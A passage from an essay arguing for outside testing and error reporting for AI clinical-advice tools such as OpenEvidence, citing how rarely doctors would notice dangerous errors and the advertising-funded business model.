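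The comparison with textbooks is imperfect because an editor has read every page of a textbook, whereas an AI tool writes a new answer to each question and usually only the doctor reads it. When the question includes a patient's age, illnesses and drugs, the answer is also closer to a colleague's advice than to a reference entry.

Another argument for light rules is that doctors will abandon a bad tool. OpenEvidence argued in a July press release that physicians know "within a handful of queries" whether an AI meets the standard of medicine, and that they don't return to tools that fail them. This is plausible for answers that are slow, vague or obviously wrong, but much less so for rare or hidden errors. If one answer in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake, a doctor who asked 285 questions would have about a 75% chance of never receiving one. A doctor who did receive one might not notice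 it, especially outside their own specialty.

Commercial incentives are a further reason for outside checks. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence's core product is free to doctors and funded by advertisements from drug and medical device companies. That doesn't show that advertisers influence the answers, but individual doctors would struggle to find out, because they would have to compare thousands of answers about advertised and unadvertised drugs.

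Under stricter rules, regulators could still let companies release updates without prior approval, but require regular testing on unpublished questions, especially about treatment, and public reports of serious errors. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of frontier models, told Spichak that a framework for continued evaluation is missing. Such a framework would have to guarantee access for independent testers, which companies can now refuse.
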